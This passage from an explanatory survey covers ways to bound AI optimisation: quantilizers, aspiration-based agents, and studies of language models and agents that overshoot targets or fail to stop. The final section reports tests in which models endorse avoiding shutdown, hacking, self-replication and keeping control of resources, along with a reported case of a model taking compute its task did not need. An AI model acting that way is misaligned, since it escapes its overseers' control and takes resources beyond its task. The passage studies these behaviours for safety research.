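Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best method available in one sense. According to *Explained Simply*, an online discussion, if all we know about the true harm is that its expected amount under the base distribution is limited, no other method achieves a higher expected utility while guaranteeing the same limit on expected harm. The discussion compares this with the current practice of training language models on human feedback with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. The penalty is a weaker safeguard because a large enough reward can outweigh it, whereas no reward can make a quantilizer exceed its 1/q limit.

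The limit applies to good results too. If a worker had a one in a billion chance of proving some difficult theorem, a 0.01-quantilizer would have at most a one in ten million chance. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that the trusted source can already do reasonably well. The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted source is. If the worker has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer's chance could be as high as 100%.

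MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make many choices in a row. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps, and the worker takes each one independently 10% of the time. The worker causes the disaster once in 100,000 attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chose a complete plan would cause it at most once in 10,000. But if it chose each step separately, and each unusual step ranked highest, it would take all five and always cause the disaster. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to complete policies for a sequence of decisions and gives an algorithm that finds such a policy in polynomial time.

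One way to train a system to quantilize is to rank demonstrations of a task by score and have the system imitate only the best fraction. But one of the researchers who proposed training AI systems to be risk-averse said in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter that training a quantilizer is still an open problem.

### Agents that aim for a range

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that do not treat more as better. Their goals are constraints, or aspirations. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying a total of ten apples and oranges for no more than one euro each. An agent with this aspiration has no reason to buy an eleventh piece of fruit.

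The agent first works out which average totals it could achieve from each situation. It then chooses an action and, if that action can't give the target average, randomises between it and a second action. Suppose the target is an average of nine paperclips and the agent has to choose between two workshops. It could make an average of anywhere from 10 to 30 in the large workshop, and from 0 to 6 in the small one. The closest it can get to nine is therefore 10 in the large workshop and 6 in the small one. If it prefers the large one, perhaps because it is safer, it goes there with a probability of 75% and aims for 10. Otherwise it goes to the small one and aims for 6, so the overall average is nine. A maximiser would go to the large workshop and aim for an average of 30.

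Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm always meets the aspiration when that is possible. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of its environment, including the probability of every outcome. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can never return to a state it has left. The computation needed to prepare for a task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states.

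The guarantee covers only averages. In the example, the agent never makes exactly nine paperclips, and an agent that tossed a coin between making none and making 18 would also meet the aspiration. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent should prefer actions that make its total more predictable. They also propose safety criteria, such as staying close to what people normally do and avoiding situations where a malfunction could cause chaos. They advise against maximising these criteria, since that could bring back the problems they want to avoid.

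An aspiration can also set limits on probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of a cup of tea and at most a 1% chance of a broken vase. A plan with a 95% chance of making tea is then good enough, so the agent has no reason to seize more resources to make success more certain. But a plan that seizes a power station and has a 99.9% chance of making tea is also good enough. The agent may choose that plan unless the designer has limited its use of electricity or one of the safety criteria makes that choice unlikely.

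The upper limit matters because an aspiration to make at least nine paperclips permits every extreme plan that makes a billion. Changing the aspiration to between nine and ten rules out any plan that makes a billion on average. An agent with an upper limit may still do some maximising in its calculations. The algorithm works out the plans with the highest and lowest average totals to establish what the agent can achieve, although it doesn't normally carry out either plan.

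### Holding a quantity within a range

Most current AI systems are language models, which have no explicit utility function, base distribution or standard for what is good enough. Their training determines when they stop. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep quantities within a range, as an animal keeps its body temperature steady. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps at every task.

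In the simplest task, the model had to keep a single level near a target. At every step it could add any amount or nothing, and the level also changed at random, drifting down by one unit a step on average. The model received one point for each unit it added. If the level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly succeeded and had no trouble adding nothing when the level was too high.

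When the task had two independent levels, each with a target of 100, some trials went badly wrong. In one, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for 41 steps, then began adding to one of them continually and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 units in a step, and finished 10,978 units above the target, by then losing almost 110,000 points a step.

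In another task, the model could divide up to ten units a step between two stocks, each with diminishing returns, and lost points if the stocks became unequal. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything into one stock and ended with 1,076 units in it and 154 in the other. Under the scoring rule, its last ten units earned less than one point but would have earned about six in the other stock. By then, it was also losing 460 points a step because the stocks were unequal. Explicitly telling the models to balance the stocks reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

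An agent with the goal of maximising its points would have kept the levels near their targets and the stocks equal, so these results don't show that the models had that goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models copied patterns in their own earlier actions or fell back on maximising when uncertain. The examples come from selected trials of two small models from 2024, and the paper gives no overall failure rates, so they are a poor guide to current systems. But they show that an AI system can keep adding to something long after its stated objective has stopped rewarding further additions.

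Training can also make an objective open-ended by accident. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that rewards often combine what people want for its own sake with things that merely help them get it. They construct a simple example in which even a slight confusion of the two leads to severe misalignment. Suppose developers give an agent one point for finishing a task, plus a thousandth of a point for each machine it has, because machines are usually useful. The task is a threshold goal, but the reward has no limit. Once the agent can get more than 1,000 machines, they earn it more reward than finishing the task does.

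### Stopping a search

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents stop using a tool that has stopped helping. The agents answered questions with a search tool that in some trials returned only irrelevant text. When asked about each result, the agents called it useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on no more than 7% of questions.

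Continuing to search was a poor gamble. For the smaller models, answering after five useless results succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When forced to answer, it got 114 right.

Instructions did not help much. Telling the smaller models that they had eight actions made them answer, but mostly on the eighth. When the limit was 16, they waited until the sixteenth and used about twice as many searches, with no more success. Stating a price for each search made little further difference. A program outside the model did work. After five useless results, it removed every option except answering. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, sometimes stopped for the right reason without help.

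These agents had the information that Russell and Wefald's rule requires, but did not act on it. *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which models choose settings for physics simulations, includes similar cases. Some models found settings that were accurate enough and then kept looking for better ones, although their instructions said that every attempt added to the total computation used. Others chose far finer settings than the task required. But some made the opposite mistake, accepting the first accurate result without noticing signs that they could get one with less computation.

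Reasoning models may also put the most effort into attempts that fail. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people and models on the same visual puzzles. Models wrote roughly twice as much on average when they got a puzzle wrong as when they got it right. Puzzle difficulty doesn't fully explain this, since failed attempts were also longer when Wang compared different models on the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early. The contrast was less clear on a test of relational reasoning, where the models made very few mistakes.

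### Stopping without a limit

Coding agents stop even when nobody gives them a budget. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked agents to write programs that play computer games. The agents could choose how long to work, up to time limits that the researchers did not disclose to them. The study includes 1,110 sessions across 19 games.

Agents that saw evidence of success, such as clearing at least 95% of their own test games, usually did some more polishing and then stopped. But in one game, a dungeon adventure, 91% of sessions never produced such evidence. The agents stopped anyway, and how much work they did first depended mostly on the model and hardly at all on the game. The typical amount ranged from 102,000 tokens of new input for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6-sol.

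A maximiser with free compute would have kept working as long as it had any chance of improving its program. Huang and Xiao found that improvement slowed early in the dungeon game, where the strongest models reached 90% of their final scores within the first 25% to 40% of a session. Stopping might therefore have been a sensible response to diminishing returns, but each model stopped after a similar amount of work in different games, which looks more like a habit from training. Huang and Xiao treat these amounts as a way to predict when agents stop, and do not claim to have found the cause.

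Agents do not reliably stop at good enough. One GPT-5.6-sol agent worked on a program to play Civilization, a strategy game, for about 190 hours and used its tools 50,000 times. It was still working when someone stopped it, and its program then lost all 16 test games.

### Reaching for more than the task needs

Tests of stopping do not measure whether a model would try to gain power or evade control to finish its task. InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues published in 2025, tests for this with 76 written scenarios covering behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, hacking and self-replication. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used it on six versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, adding one of two short instructions to each scenario. One instruction encouraged the model to finish its task without interruption and keep control of the resources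 it needed. The other told it to be transparent and obey attempts to override it.

The larger version trained to follow instructions proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 81.69% of scenarios with the first instruction and 2.82% with the second. Versions without that training responded less to the instructions. The rate for the larger of these fell from 60% to about 25%.

Such a large difference suggests that the wording of a request can matter more than any fixed tendency in the model. But the models only described what they would do, another AI model judged the answers, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into small differences. The test also doesn't measure how many resources a model would take before stopping.

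AI agents with no task may not seek more resources. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that no agent asked for greater capabilities in any of 18 runs. This is weak evidence about agents with a task, because the argument for instrumental convergence starts from a goal that more resources would help achieve.

At least one model has used computing resources for something its task did not require. The online post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* quotes the model's developers, who said that nobody had prompted it to do this and described the events as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" during training with rewards. The model might have taken the resources because they helped it earn rewards, in which case more compute would be valuable to it. It might instead have been trying out whatever its tools allowed, which would not necessarily make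 more compute valuable to it.
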